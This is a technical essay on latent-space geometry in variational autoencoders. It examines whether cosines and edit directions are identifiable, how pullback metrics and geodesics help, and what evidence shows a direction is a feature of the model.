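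In a VAE, the fixed standard normal prior penalizes stretching a latent coordinate. Suppose a coordinate's posterior means have a variance of 0.9 and the encoder's noise has a variance of 0.1. The coordinate then adds about 1.2 to the KL term on average. Stretching it tenfold raises the variances to 90 and 10 and the KL contribution to about 48, without improving the reconstruction. Training with $\beta = 1$ would undo the stretch. In the autoencoders of text-to-image models, $\beta$ is around one millionth, so the same stretch raises the loss by only about 0.00005 per coordinate, and the objective barely constrains the scale of each channel.

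Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out what this freedom does to cosines in the linear models that many recommender systems use. Such a model approximates a table $X$, which records the items each user has consumed, by

$$X \approx X A B^\top$$

where the rows of $XA$ are the users' vectors and the rows of $B$ are the items' vectors. Multiplying a column of $A$ by any number and dividing the same column of $B$ by that number leaves the product unchanged. If training penalizes only the size of $AB^\top$, all these solutions are equally good, yet their cosines differ. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of scale gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable choices of scale produced very different patterns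 of cosines between the items.

When the penalty applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately, it fixes their scale and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the most meaningful ones. The KL term of a VAE resembles this penalty because it acts directly on the codes. Steck and colleagues expect cosines in deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

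### Bending straight lines

Some transformations change angles without violating the prior. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, gave an example that rotates each code around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin:

$$\theta(z) = \sin(\pi \|z\|)$$

The angle is in radians. The rotation turns each circle around the origin as a whole, and the standard normal density is constant on each circle, so the codes keep their distribution. If the decoder first undoes the rotation, the model generates the same images with the same probabilities.

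However, the transformation bends straight lines. The codes (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1.5, 0) lie on a straight line, but the transformation moves them to (0.27, 0.42), (1, 0) and (0.81, −1.26), which are not on a straight line. Suppose a smile broadens steadily along the original line. The transformed model produces the same series of faces along a curve, and its own straight lines produce different series. The distribution of images therefore does not determine whether an attribute has a straight direction, let alone its angle to another one. Hauberg concluded that successful vector arithmetic on latent codes is either luck or the result of unspecified aspects of the model.

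### How the diagonal posterior narrows the choice

One of those aspects is the encoder's diagonal posterior. Hauberg calls the bent model equally optimal, which is true of its fit to the data but generally not of its ELBO when the encoder can output only uncorrelated noise. Near the code (1, 0), the transformation changes a small step $(a, b)$ into

$$(a,\; b - \pi a)$$

A small round cloud of codes around (1, 0) becomes a narrow, slanted ellipse with a correlation of −0.95 between the two coordinates, a shape that a diagonal Gaussian cannot have. If the round cloud was the exact posterior in the original model, the best diagonal approximation in the bent model lowers the ELBO by about 1.2 for the corresponding image. An encoder with a full covariance matrix could output the slanted ellipse with almost no loss in ELBO. The diagonal restriction, which Rolínek and colleagues found to align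 the latent axes, therefore also discourages this kind of bending.

Kumar and Poole proved that their argument about rotations also covers other transformations that mix the coordinates and leave the prior unchanged. The proof applies only when the transformation turns every posterior the encoder can output into one it cannot, and when the original model's best posterior is unique. They also checked that the unique solution in their two-dimensional experiments did not come from a bias in the optimization algorithm.

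The restriction penalizes strong bending much more than weak bending. Rotating the codes by a tenth of Hauberg's angle adds a penalty of about 0.05, compared with 1.2 for the full angle at the same code. Practical training runs often stop short of the optimum, so they may not eliminate differences this small. The angles in a trained VAE also depend on the form of the encoder's noise.

### Measuring angles in the image

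The angle between two edits no longer depends on the latent coordinates if we measure it between the resulting image changes. A small latent step $u$ changes the image by approximately $Ju$, where $J$ is the decoder Jacobian. The dot product of the image changes for two steps $u$ and $v$ is

$$(Ju) \cdot (Jv) = u^\top J^\top J\, v = u^\top G\, v, \qquad G = J^\top J$$

The matrix $G$ is the pullback metric, which *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) describes as a standard tool for studying the latent spaces of generative models. It gives the pullback angle:

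$$\cos\theta_G = \frac{u^\top G\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top G\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top G\, v}}$$

Take a decoder with two latent coordinates and three pixels. A unit step along the first axis changes the pixels by (1, 1, 0), and a unit step along the second changes them by (0, 1, 1). Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The latent axes are perpendicular, but steps along them change the image in directions 60 degrees apart (cosine 1/2), because both steps brighten the middle pixel. The latent step (1, −2) is at 63 degrees to the first axis, but it changes the pixels by (1, −1, −2), which is perpendicular to the change produced by a step along that axis.

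Stretching the latent space does not change the pullback angle. In the original coordinates, the step (1, 1) changes the pixels by (1, 2, 1) and the step (1, −1) changes them by (1, 0, −1), which are perpendicular changes. After the second coordinate is stretched tenfold, the steps become (1, 10) and (1, −10), but a unit step along the second axis now changes the pixels by only (0, 0.1, 0.1), so the two steps change the image exactly as before. The pullback cosine stays at 0, while the ordinary cosine falls from 0 to −0.98.

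To measure a pullback angle without computing the full Jacobian, one can edit the same face slightly along each direction, subtract the unedited reconstruction from both results, and take the cosine between the two difference images. Because $G$ changes from code to code in a nonlinear decoder, the result applies only to that face. A general claim about two attributes needs the average over many faces and some measure of the spread.

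An edit along probe weights depends on the scale of the latent coordinates, even if one uses the pullback angle. After the stretch, the weights (1, 1) become (1, 0.1), and an edit along them changes the pixels by (1, 1.01, 0.01) instead of (1, 2, 1). Using the covariance matrix to convert the weights to a pattern, as Haufe and colleagues proposed, removes this dependence.

### When pullback angles are identifiable

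Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, proved that pullback angles are identifiable for models with smooth decoders that meet four assumptions:

- The latent space is compact, which in practice means closed and bounded.
- The decoder is injective, so no two codes produce the same image.
- The Jacobian has full column rank, so every small latent step changes the image.
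- All decoders in the model class can produce the same set of images.

The proof compares two models, $a$ and $b$, that generate the same distribution of images. For any code $z$ in model $a$, exactly one code in model $b$ produces the same image. Call it $A(z)$, so that $f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z)$, where $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the decoders. Differentiating both sides gives

$$J_b J_A = J_a$$

A small step $u$ in model $a$ corresponds to the step $J_A u$ in model $b$, and the equation means that both steps change the image in the same way. Angles, curve lengths and volumes under the pullback metric are therefore the same in both models.

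Ordinary Euclidean distances and angles have no such guarantee. Syrota and colleagues proved that Euclidean measurements can be identifiable only if the surface formed by all decodable images is flat, meaning it has zero curvature. A flat surface can still bend through pixel space, as a rolled-up sheet of paper does, but a sphere is not flat. Some researchers deliberately train for flatness. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) trains VAEs for single-cell data towards a Euclidean latent space, then checks how closely straight-line distances agree with distances under the pullback metric.

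This result, like Locatello and colleagues' theorem, concerns only what the distribution of images determines. Retrained VAEs can still give the same Euclidean angle because of the diagonal posterior.

The theorem also does not apply directly to mean-difference vectors, because it covers only corresponding small steps at corresponding codes. After a bending transformation, the average of a group's transformed codes is generally not the transformed version of their original average. Two models that generate the same images can therefore have mean-difference vectors that change a face differently, and measuring the angle in the image does not correct this.

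Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, described a procedure that avoids the problem. It uses geodesics, the curves that are shortest under the pullback metric:

1. Replace each group's average with its Fréchet mean, the point with the smallest total squared geodesic distance to the group's codes.
2. Replace the difference between the averages with the starting direction of the geodesic from one Fréchet mean to the other.
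3. Carry this direction to the code of a new face by parallel translation, which preserves lengths and angles.
4. Follow the geodesic that starts in this direction, for the same length.

Geodesics and parallel translation are identifiable under the theorem's assumptions, and so is the Fréchet mean when it is unique. Shao and colleagues used the procedure to open closed mouths and turn black hair blond. The results looked similar to those of ordinary vector arithmetic.

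An ordinary VAE may not meet the assumptions, since its decoder is not necessarily injective. If a coordinate has no effect on the decoder's output, two assumptions fail, because different values of that coordinate produce the same image and the corresponding column of the Jacobian is zero. Nagano and colleagues' digit model had 86 inactive coordinates out of 100, though in practice a decoder may still respond very slightly to such coordinates.

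### Comparing retrained models

Syrota and colleagues tested the theory by training 30 models with different random seeds. They chose 100 pairs of test images and measured the Euclidean and geodesic distances between each pair's codes in every model. For each pair and each type of distance, they divided the standard deviation across models by the mean. This coefficient of variation is low if the distance varies little between models.

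| | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Three classes of digits | Celebrity faces |
| Latent coordinates | 2 | 64 |
| Injective decoder | Yes, by design | Not guaranteed |
| t-statistic | −8.64 | −22.33 |
| Reported p-value | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Geodesic distances varied less than Euclidean distances on both datasets. The negative t-statistics support this conclusion, but the description of the statistical test is odd. The stated null hypothesis is that geodesic distances vary less, and a p-value of 1.00 is treated as strong evidence for it. A high p-value only means that there was no evidence against the null hypothesis. With the usual null hypothesis, that geodesic distances vary at least as much as Euclidean ones, the p-values would be close to 0. They would still overstate the certainty somewhat, because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and are not independent.

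The experiment measured distances, not angles. If two models' latent spaces differ only in scale, their Euclidean distances differ but their cosines do not, so some of the measured instability may be irrelevant to angles. Syrota and colleagues also computed the geodesics with an ensemble of eight decoders, which may itself have made those distances more stable. A direct test for angles would compute the same two attribute directions in all 30 models and compare the spread of the ordinary cosines with that of the pullback cosines.

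### Similarity of direction, activation and effect

Even in a single model with fixed coordinates, similar directions need not have similar effects. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, examined this problem for sparse autoencoders in language models. Each entry in such a dictionary has a vector and an activation, which is the vector's coefficient on a given input. They distinguish three ways to compare two entries:

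| Similarity | What it compares | Counterpart for attributes in a face VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The entries' vectors | The ordinary cosine between two attribute directions |
| Activation | Whether the entries are active on the same inputs | Whether the attributes occur in the same photographs |
| Effect | The output changes from removing each entry's contribution | Whether edits along the two directions change the image in the same way |

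The angle between two entries' vectors does not determine how often the entries are active together. Two entries can have the same vector and never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular vectors and always be active together.

The effect depends on both. If the rest of the network is linear, with a constant Jacobian $J$, then

$$\text{effect similarity} = \text{activation similarity} \times \cos\theta_G$$

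where $\theta_G$ is the pullback angle between the two vectors, with the language model's output in place of the image. Two entries that are rarely active together therefore have a low effect similarity under this measure, even if their vectors change the output in the same way.

Suvorikova and colleagues also constructed nearly parallel vectors with opposite effects. For example, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the first coordinate has no effect on the rest of the network, only the second coordinates, 0.1 and −0.1, matter, so the output changes are exact opposites.

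The same can happen in a VAE if the shared part of two directions lies in coordinates that don't affect the decoder's output. This is more likely with probe directions than with mean-difference vectors, because a probe can have large weights in coordinates that hardly vary. The constructed examples prove that the three similarities can disagree, but they don't show how often this happens in trained models. The paper's experiments, on four language models, mainly compare activation patterns.

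### How flat are trained decoders?

The decoders of real VAEs may be nearly flat, which would ease these concerns. Shao and colleagues first tested their method on an artificial saddle-shaped surface, where the geodesic between two points was about 35% shorter than the decoded straight line. The difference was much smaller in the VAEs with 32 latent coordinates that they trained on CelebA and on photographs of house numbers. Syrota and colleagues likewise found that straight lines and geodesics in their CelebA model produced very similar series of faces.

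Shao and colleagues also tested whether geodesic distances group images better. They took 100 faces for each combination of black or blond hair with an open or closed mouth. Their score was the share of the total squared distance that lies between faces in different groups. They called the geodesic score of 0.778 slightly higher than the Euclidean score of 0.764. But the score would be 0.752 if all the faces were equally far apart. The geodesic score is about twice as far above that baseline as the Euclidean one, although both distances separate the groups weakly. For the house numbers, both scores were about 0.902, almost exactly what equal distances would give.

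Some of the apparent flatness may come from how decoders fill gaps in the data. Hauberg placed data on a circle and trained smooth decoders, including an ordinary VAE. Because the decoders interpolated smoothly across the empty middle, the shortest paths ran almost straight through it. When the VAE's uncertainty grew with distance from the data, and the metric included that uncertainty, the paths followed the circle. Shao and colleagues used the decoder without such uncertainty. This omission matters more for long paths than for small edits, because Hauberg's analysis suggests that the metric is reliable close to the training data.

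Latent angles can differ from image angles even when the decoder is flat. The three-pixel decoder above is linear, so its images form a plane and straight latent lines are geodesics, yet its perpendicular axes cause image changes 60 degrees apart. The diagonal posterior encourages the axes to have perpendicular effects, but other pairs of perpendicular directions may not. For example, if unit steps along two axes cause perpendicular image changes of length 3 and 1, the latent directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at a right angle, but their image changes have a cosine of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Near-flatness is therefore better evidence that straight edits are reasonable than that the angles between them are meaningful.

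### Angles between codes after retraining

Another reply is that latent angles change little in practice when researchers retrain a model. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) replaced each code with a list of its cosines to the codes of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. These lists stay the same if retraining only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the latent space. The method assumes that retraining preserves angles, so its success is evidence for that assumption.

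They trained autoencoders and VAEs five times each on four image datasets, then combined the encoder from one run with the decoder from another. The table gives the mean squared reconstruction errors, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Input to the decoder | Encoder and decoder from the same run | From different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Ordinary codes | 1.6 | 100.6 |
| Autoencoder | Cosines to anchors | 2.8 | 8.2 |
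| VAE | Ordinary codes | 2.8 | 91.3 |
| VAE | Cosines to anchors | 5.2 | 15.0 |

The cosines transferred between training runs far better than the codes did, although the error still nearly tripled when the VAE's encoder and decoder came from different runs. The models were trained using the cosines, which may have made the cosines more stable than in an ordinary VAE. This limitation does not apply to a separate experiment in which Moschella and colleagues compared about 20,000 words in two existing sets of word vectors, trained on different data. The average cosine between a word's original vectors in the two sets was 0.01. It rose to 0.86 when each vector was replaced by a list of its cosines to 300 anchors.

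These angles are measured from the origin between individual examples, not between attribute directions. But a mean-difference vector is a combination of codes, so if retraining only rotated and uniformly rescaled all the codes, it would also preserve the angles between mean-difference vectors. Approximate agreement between codes supports only approximate agreement between directions, and a weak attribute's direction can be sensitive to small differences. López and Triesch's high cosines between separately trained VAEs also suggest agreement across training runs, although shuffled ratings reproduced most of it.

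Syrota and colleagues accept that Euclidean comparisons can be robust enough to be useful but report that geodesic distances are more robust. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) combines the two approaches by using pullback geometry instead of cosines to anchors to describe each example.

### The choice of image metric

The pullback angle depends on how one measures differences between images. So far every pixel has counted equally. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) gives the general form of the metric:

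$$G = J^\top G_X J$$

where $G_X$ defines lengths and angles between image changes. In the three-pixel example, let the middle pixel count $w$ times as much as the others. The pullback cosine between the two latent axes is then $w/(1+w)$. It is 0.5 for $w = 1$, as before, but 0.09 for $w = 0.1$ and 0.91 for $w = 10$. The angle ranges from 85 to 25 degrees, although the model, the directions and the images are the same.

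Syrota and colleagues argue that most data have units of measurement, which help in choosing a metric, and that stating the choice makes an analysis more transparent. Photographs have units of brightness, but equal changes in brightness are not equally noticeable. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* points out that pixel distances match human perception poorly. Features from an ordinary image classifier do not fully solve the problem, because imperceptible changes to an image can alter them strongly. *Beyond Local Linearity* describes another option, a model of perceptual responses whose pullback metric predicts which image distortions people notice most and least.

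For a VAE trained with squared pixel error, the pixel metric is still a natural way to describe the decoder, since it measures differences between images as the training objective does. Under this metric, the angle between two edits depends heavily on which parts of the image they change. Adding a smile mainly changes the mouth and cheeks, and adding eyeglasses mainly changes the area around the eyes, so the angle between these edits should be close to 90 degrees even if smiles and eyeglasses always occurred together in the photographs.

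## Does a working edit show that the direction is a feature of the model?

A feature is a quantity that the model itself represents and uses, and a convincing edit is only part of the evidence for one. An edit that reliably adds a smile shows that the decoder can draw smiles and that moving along the direction produces them, but not that the model represents smiling as a single quantity. Suppose a decoder has one coordinate for the width of the mouth and another for the height of the cheeks. A step that raises both produces a smile, although nothing in the model represents smiling itself.

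### Four claims about a direction

A phrase such as "the smile direction" can express any of four claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the attribute from the code | The probe predicts the attribute on new images better than a constant guess would |
| Moving along the direction changes the attribute | A classifier that takes pixels as input detects the change in new images |
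| Moving along the direction changes little else | Classifiers for other attributes give nearly the same outputs before and after the edit |
| The model's own computation is organised around the attribute | Interventions inside the networks show that they handle the attribute as one quantity, over the range it has in real images |

A working edit does not show that the direction is a feature of the model. Even an edit that changes only the intended attribute can combine several things that the model handles separately, as with the mouth and the cheeks. An edit can also change other attributes, as when White's original smile vector changed how masculine the face looked. Predicting an attribute is weaker evidence still, since the best probe in the brain-imaging example predicted the attribute well but was a poor direction for edits.

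### Why the decoder's response is weak evidence

Almost any step in latent space changes the image. Let $c_j$ be the columns of the decoder Jacobian $J$, and let $u$ be a random direction of length 1 in a space with $d$ coordinates. For small steps, the average squared change in the image per unit of step length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ju\|^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \|c_j\|^2$$

This equals the average over the latent axes, so a random direction affects the image about as much as a typical coordinate does.

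*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each coordinate affects the image in six types of VAE, each with ten coordinates. On CelebA, all ten coordinates in every type affected the image enough to count as active, but hardly any was specific to one of the ten labelled attributes. The disentanglement score, which is 1 if each coordinate helps to predict only one attribute and 0 if it is equally important for all of them, stayed below 0.1.

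A person then has to decide which of these responses to name. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested this step with 300 people. The participants watched faces change along 11 coordinates of well-disentangled β-VAEs and chose a label for each from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32% chose the most popular label, compared with about 12% expected by chance, and agreement ranged from 11% to 71% across coordinates. Some of the disagreement was between close concepts, such as eye distance and eye size, so the figures somewhat understate how recognisable the changes were. Still, a researcher working alone may give a traversal a label that most people would not choose.

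An intervention can also work by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for activation patching in language models. This technique runs a network on input B but replaces some of its internal activations with those from input A. Patching along one direction $v$ of length 1 replaces only the component along $v$:

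$$a_B' = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. The rest of the network ignores the first number and responds only to the second. Patching along either axis then has no effect, because the first number doesn't matter and the second is the same for both inputs. But patching along $v$ = (0.71, 0.71) turns B's activation into

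$$(-1, 0) + 1.41 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value that neither input produces, and the output can change as if B had A's property. The direction seems to carry the property because it combines a number that differs between the inputs with another that affects the output. Replacing B's whole activation with A's changes it from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) but leaves the output the same, which shows that the direction only appeared to carry the property.

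Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model whose task was to identify which of two people in a sentence received something. Patching along it changed the answer, although earlier work had found that the layer containing it contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that carried the information, and confirmed it with further experiments on the model's mechanism. The technique can therefore find real features, but a change in the output is not enough to identify them.

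The illusion is less likely in the latent code of an ordinary VAE, because it requires codes that vary with the attribute in a direction the decoder ignores. Storing such information raises the KL term without improving the reconstruction, so training discourages it. This effect is negligible in the autoencoders of text-to-image models, because their $\beta$ is so small, and it does not extend to the hidden layers of any VAE. The risk also depends on how the direction is chosen. In the two-number example, the mean-difference vector is (2, 0), which has no component along the second axis and so cannot produce the illusion, but a direction that an algorithm chose for its effect on the output can.

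### Reasons to think that some directions are features

Edits carry over to new images. The bangs that Larsen and colleagues added matched each person's hair, so the decoder must have combined the edit with information about the rest of the face. But a smile edit that combined separate mouth and cheek coordinates would also carry over to new faces. This evidence therefore supports the claim that the edit is general, but it doesn't show that the model represents the attribute as a single quantity.

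Similar directions also recur across separately trained models. This would be unlikely if a human judge had merely picked a few nameable directions from many arbitrary ones. Higgins and colleagues found that their well-disentangled models had learned approximately the same coordinates, and showed participants coordinates that matched across two models. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, a later study of face processing in the human brain, compares its own VAE with a network that others had trained to recover 3D shape, texture and lighting from faces. Many dimensions matched, even though the VAE had learned its own without labels.

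Higgins and colleagues chose their models with the Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, which gives a high score to a model whose coordinates match those of models trained from other random starts. This explains part of the recurrence in their study, because the score favors models that agree. The attractiveness direction of López and Triesch transferred between models that were not selected this way, but much of its similarity also appeared when the ratings were shuffled.

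A third reason comes from the training objective. Rolínek and colleagues showed that the diagonal posterior favours axes with orthogonal effects on the image, so training singles out some axes whether or not anyone inspects a traversal. This supports treating the axes as the model's own coordinates, but it gives much less support for treating a smile vector that runs obliquely across many of them as a feature of the model.

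### Matching coordinates to neurons in macaques

The strongest evidence that the axes are more than a human choice comes from recordings of macaque neurons. Higgins and colleagues asked whether single coordinates of a β-VAE correspond to single neurons. They reused recordings from 159 neurons in the face area AM of two macaques that had looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs, with ten random starts for each of 40 values of $\beta$ between 0.5 and 20, and kept 51 well-disentangled models.

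To compare a model with the recordings, they predicted each neuron's responses from the model's coordinates, using a form of linear regression that sets unneeded weights to zero. Their alignment score is high when a single coordinate has most of the weight for each neuron. Ordinary measures of how well a model predicts neurons would be unsuitable because they stay the same when the latent space is rotated, whereas the alignment score depends on the axes.

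The main results were as follows:

- The β-VAEs aligned better with the neurons than every other model did. These included an ordinary VAE, a plain autoencoder, PCA, two face classifiers and a handcrafted model of faces that had been the best available.
- Random groups of neurons, compared with the full set of 159, scored no higher than the β-VAEs. The test found no reliable difference between them ($p = 0.43$).
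- Replacing the neurons with random weighted averages of all the neurons sharply lowered the scores, so the coordinates matched individual neurons better than mixtures of them.
- Across all 400 models, the alignment score had a correlation of 0.96 with the disentanglement ranking. The relation also held among models with the same $\beta$.

The averages are an extreme control because each one mixes all the neurons. A rotation that mixed only a few neurons at a time would show more precisely how much the match depends on the axes. The finding that alignment is better than for PCA and the ordinary VAE does not depend on this control.

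In a second test, Higgins and colleagues paired each coordinate with one neuron, estimated the coordinate from that neuron's response, and gave the estimates to the decoder to produce a picture. With 12 neurons, the β-VAE produced recognisable versions of faces that were not in its training data. The ordinary VAE needed 27 neurons and the plain autoencoder 30. When 300 people ranked the pictures by how closely they resembled the originals, those from the β-VAE and the ordinary VAE ranked about equally, and both ranked above those from the autoencoder.

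The match covers only part of what the neurons encode. A single β-VAE coordinate explained more than half as much variance as all 50 coordinates of the handcrafted model together in only about 10% of neurons. The photographs were also unusually uniform, showing frontal faces without facial hair or strong expressions, so the study provides little evidence about beards or eyeglasses. According to the later study of the human brain, the dimensions of its VAE do not seem to represent fine details such as the relative position and size of the eyes, although earlier work had found that primate face areas represent them.

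A researcher's choice of labels does not easily explain this agreement with a separate visual system. The agreement suggests that the axes of a well-disentangled β-VAE are natural coordinates for describing faces. But the study compares the coordinates with neurons. It does not examine how the VAE's hidden layers compute them or how the decoder uses them. The evidence also concerns the axes of selected models, while most attribute directions in the literature are mean-difference vectors or probe weights in ordinary VAEs.

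### A perfect probe without a uniform edit

A probe can be perfect even when equal steps along its direction have very unequal effects. Sugiura, in *Predicting Steerability in Generative Models*, gives an example with two standard normal coordinates. The strength of the attribute is

$$c = z_1 e^{k z_2}$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. The exponential is always positive, so $c$ is positive exactly when $z_1$ is. A probe that uses only $z_1$ therefore predicts the sign of $c$ without error, but the size of $c$ depends on both coordinates. With $k = 1$, raising $z_1$ from 1 to 2 increases the strength by 0.14 if $z_2 = -2$, by 1 if $z_2 = 0$, and by 7.4 if $z_2 = 2$. The same edit is about 55 times as strong for one code as for another.

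The probe ignores $z_2$ because its influence averages out. For standard normal codes, the best linear weights equal the average gradient of $c$:

$$w = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(e^{k z_2},\; k z_1 e^{k z_2}\right)\right] = \left(e^{k^2/2},\; 0\right)$$

Raising $z_2$ increases $c$ when $z_1$ is positive and decreases it when $z_1$ is negative, and the two cases cancel.

The problem is not visible with yes-or-no labels like those of CelebA. If the labels recorded the attribute's strength, the best linear regression would explain only a fraction $e^{-k^2}$ of the variance in strength, or 37% for $k = 1$. Sugiura concludes that no single direction controls the attribute. That is true of its strength, but raising $z_1$ always increases $c$, and a large enough step always makes $c$ positive. The example is therefore a stronger objection to treating $\alpha$ as a uniform scale than to using the direction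 to add or remove an attribute.

Sugiura proposes a gradient-based score to detect such cases. The method trains a small network to estimate a concept from decoded images, then computes the gradient of that estimate with respect to the latent coordinates at many codes. After PCA on the gradients, the score is the variance of the leading component divided by the average variance of the others. A high score should mean that the concept's influence lies along one direction.

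Sugiura applied the score to a ten-coordinate VAE trained on dSprites, a β-VAE variant that specifically penalizes statistical dependence between coordinates. The table shows results for some of the concepts, averaged over three random starts.

| Concept | Concentration score | Probe $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 17.5 | 0.958 |
| Vertical position | 14.3 | 0.909 |
| Scale | 11.2 | 0.818 |
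| Radial position | 10.5 | 0.844 |
| Perimeter | 8.9 | 0.933 |
| Area | 6.3 | 0.962 |

Area had the best probe and the lowest concentration score. It was not one of the factors used to make dSprites, and it depends on both shape and scale, so an edit meant only to increase area might enlarge a heart or replace it with a square.

However, Sugiura ran no edits, so the study does not test whether a low score predicts a bad edit. The results also omit orientation, the remaining dSprites factor. The score itself is flawed because PCA subtracts the average gradient before measuring variance. If $c = z_1$, the gradient is (1, 0) at every code, and subtracting the average leaves zero, although one direction controls the concept perfectly. In the exponential example with $k = 1$, the leading component after subtraction points along $z_2$, which doesn't affect the sign. The high $R^2$ for area suggests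 that area's gradient is fairly constant, so its low score may partly reflect this subtraction.

### Interventions inside VAEs

Roy and colleagues went beyond traversals by intervening at several points in the network. They trained six types of VAE on five datasets with three random starts each, for 90 models in all. They changed factors in the input, moved single latent coordinates, and replaced hidden-layer activations with those from another image. To measure causal effect, they varied one coordinate from −3 to 3 and averaged the squared change in the decoded image.

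The table compares the ordinary VAE with a β-VAE ($\beta = 4$) on four datasets. 3DShapes, called Shapes3D earlier, contains computer-generated rooms, and SmallNORB contains greyscale photographs of toys.

| Dataset | Causal effect, ordinary VAE | Causal effect, β-VAE | Disentanglement, ordinary VAE | Disentanglement, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.2 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 3DShapes | 22.8 | 18.8 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
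| CelebA | 15.9 | 14.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| SmallNORB | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

On dSprites and 3DShapes, the better-disentangled models had weaker causal effects, with correlations of −0.95 and −0.98, each across only four or five types of VAE. The paper's conclusion extends this trade-off to every dataset, but the correlations for CelebA and SmallNORB were positive and not statistically significant, and the disentanglement score could not be computed reliably on the fifth dataset. A separate series of models on dSprites gives more convincing evidence. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 16 lowered the effect steadily from 8.1 to 3.1, while disentanglement rose unevenly from 0.09 to 0.57.

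Where the trade-off holds, it is a reason not to treat the size of an edit's effect as evidence that a direction is a feature, because the models whose coordinates changed the image most also mixed the factors most in those coordinates.

The interventions on hidden layers gave little evidence of separate pathways for separate factors. In the encoder of a β-VAE trained on dSprites, changes of shape, scale, orientation and position all affected the convolutional layers in nearly the same way. Specialisation appeared mainly in the final linear map from the last convolutional layer to the posterior means. If that is right, the factors first separate at the latent axes, and the earlier layers are not organised around them. The layer-by-layer numbers need caution because the measured contribution was about 0.12 to 0.15 in the first two layers and 0.001 in the third, yet all information about the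 image has to pass through the third layer to reach the code.

Whether a unit counts as specialised can also depend on how specialisation is measured. When Roy and colleagues judged units by their effect on the output, every unit appeared to respond to a single factor. In their preliminary study, which used changes in activation instead, only 27% to 59% of units counted as specialised. On CelebA, the β-VAE had more separate internal responses to different attributes than the ordinary VAE but slightly worse disentanglement. Roy and colleagues suggest that each separate pathway may encode a mixture of correlated attributes. A network can therefore have distinct parts that do not correspond to the labels.

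A failed edit does not prove that a feature is absent, either. One of the six types, the VQ-VAE, replaces each code with the nearest entry in a fixed list of vectors. A moderate change to the code often leads back to the same entry, so the image stays the same. The average effect on dSprites was only 0.17, although this model had the lowest reconstruction error. A more suitable intervention for such a model would swap one entry for another.

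### What the follow-up on tables of data adds

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, extended the method to tables, such as census and credit records. They trained 75 models of five types on four such tables and dSprites. They also changed the measure of causal effect, because a fixed sweep from −3 to 3 can push a coordinate far outside the values it normally takes. The new sweep covers three standard deviations on either side of the mean, where the standard deviation is either the spread of the posterior means or the typical width of the posterior, whichever is larger.

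They calculate that the fixed sweep overstates the effect tenfold if that standard deviation is 0.1. They call such values common under a strong KL penalty, but this is doubtful. In a VAE that has reached its best scale, the variance of the posterior means and the average posterior variance add up to 1, so the larger of the two corresponding standard deviations is at least 0.71. The fixed sweep then overstates the effect by at most a factor of 1.4. Tenfold errors are more plausible in autoencoders whose KL penalty is too weak to set the scale. With the new measure, the effect on dSprites was still weaker for the β-VAE (0.133) than for the ordinary VAE (0.168).

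Across the 75 models, the causal effect had a correlation of −0.89 with the reconstruction error, so models that rebuilt their input poorly also tended to respond weakly to changes in the code. The most extreme case was a β-VAE trained on census records. Its average effect was 0.0003, about 260 times smaller than in the ordinary VAE, and its reconstruction error was twice as high. A strong response to edits may therefore reflect the quality of the decoder more than the meaning of a particular direction.

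The follow-up also compared its measure of specialisation, a modularity score, with a random baseline. The score is high when each latent coordinate responds to only one group of related columns, such as education or employment. It averaged 0.099 with meaningful groups and 0.080 with random ones, so most of the score did not depend on the groups' meaning. The average on tables was 0.092, about a quarter lower than the 0.125 on dSprites, although the abstract gives the difference as 50%. Roy and colleagues attribute the gap to correlations between table columns, since the factors in dSprites are independent.

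### More features than coordinates

So far we have assumed that a VAE has at most as many features as latent coordinates. A network may be able to store more features than that by giving them overlapping vectors, which is called superposition. This works if only a few features are active at a time, because they then interfere little with each other. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding such features.

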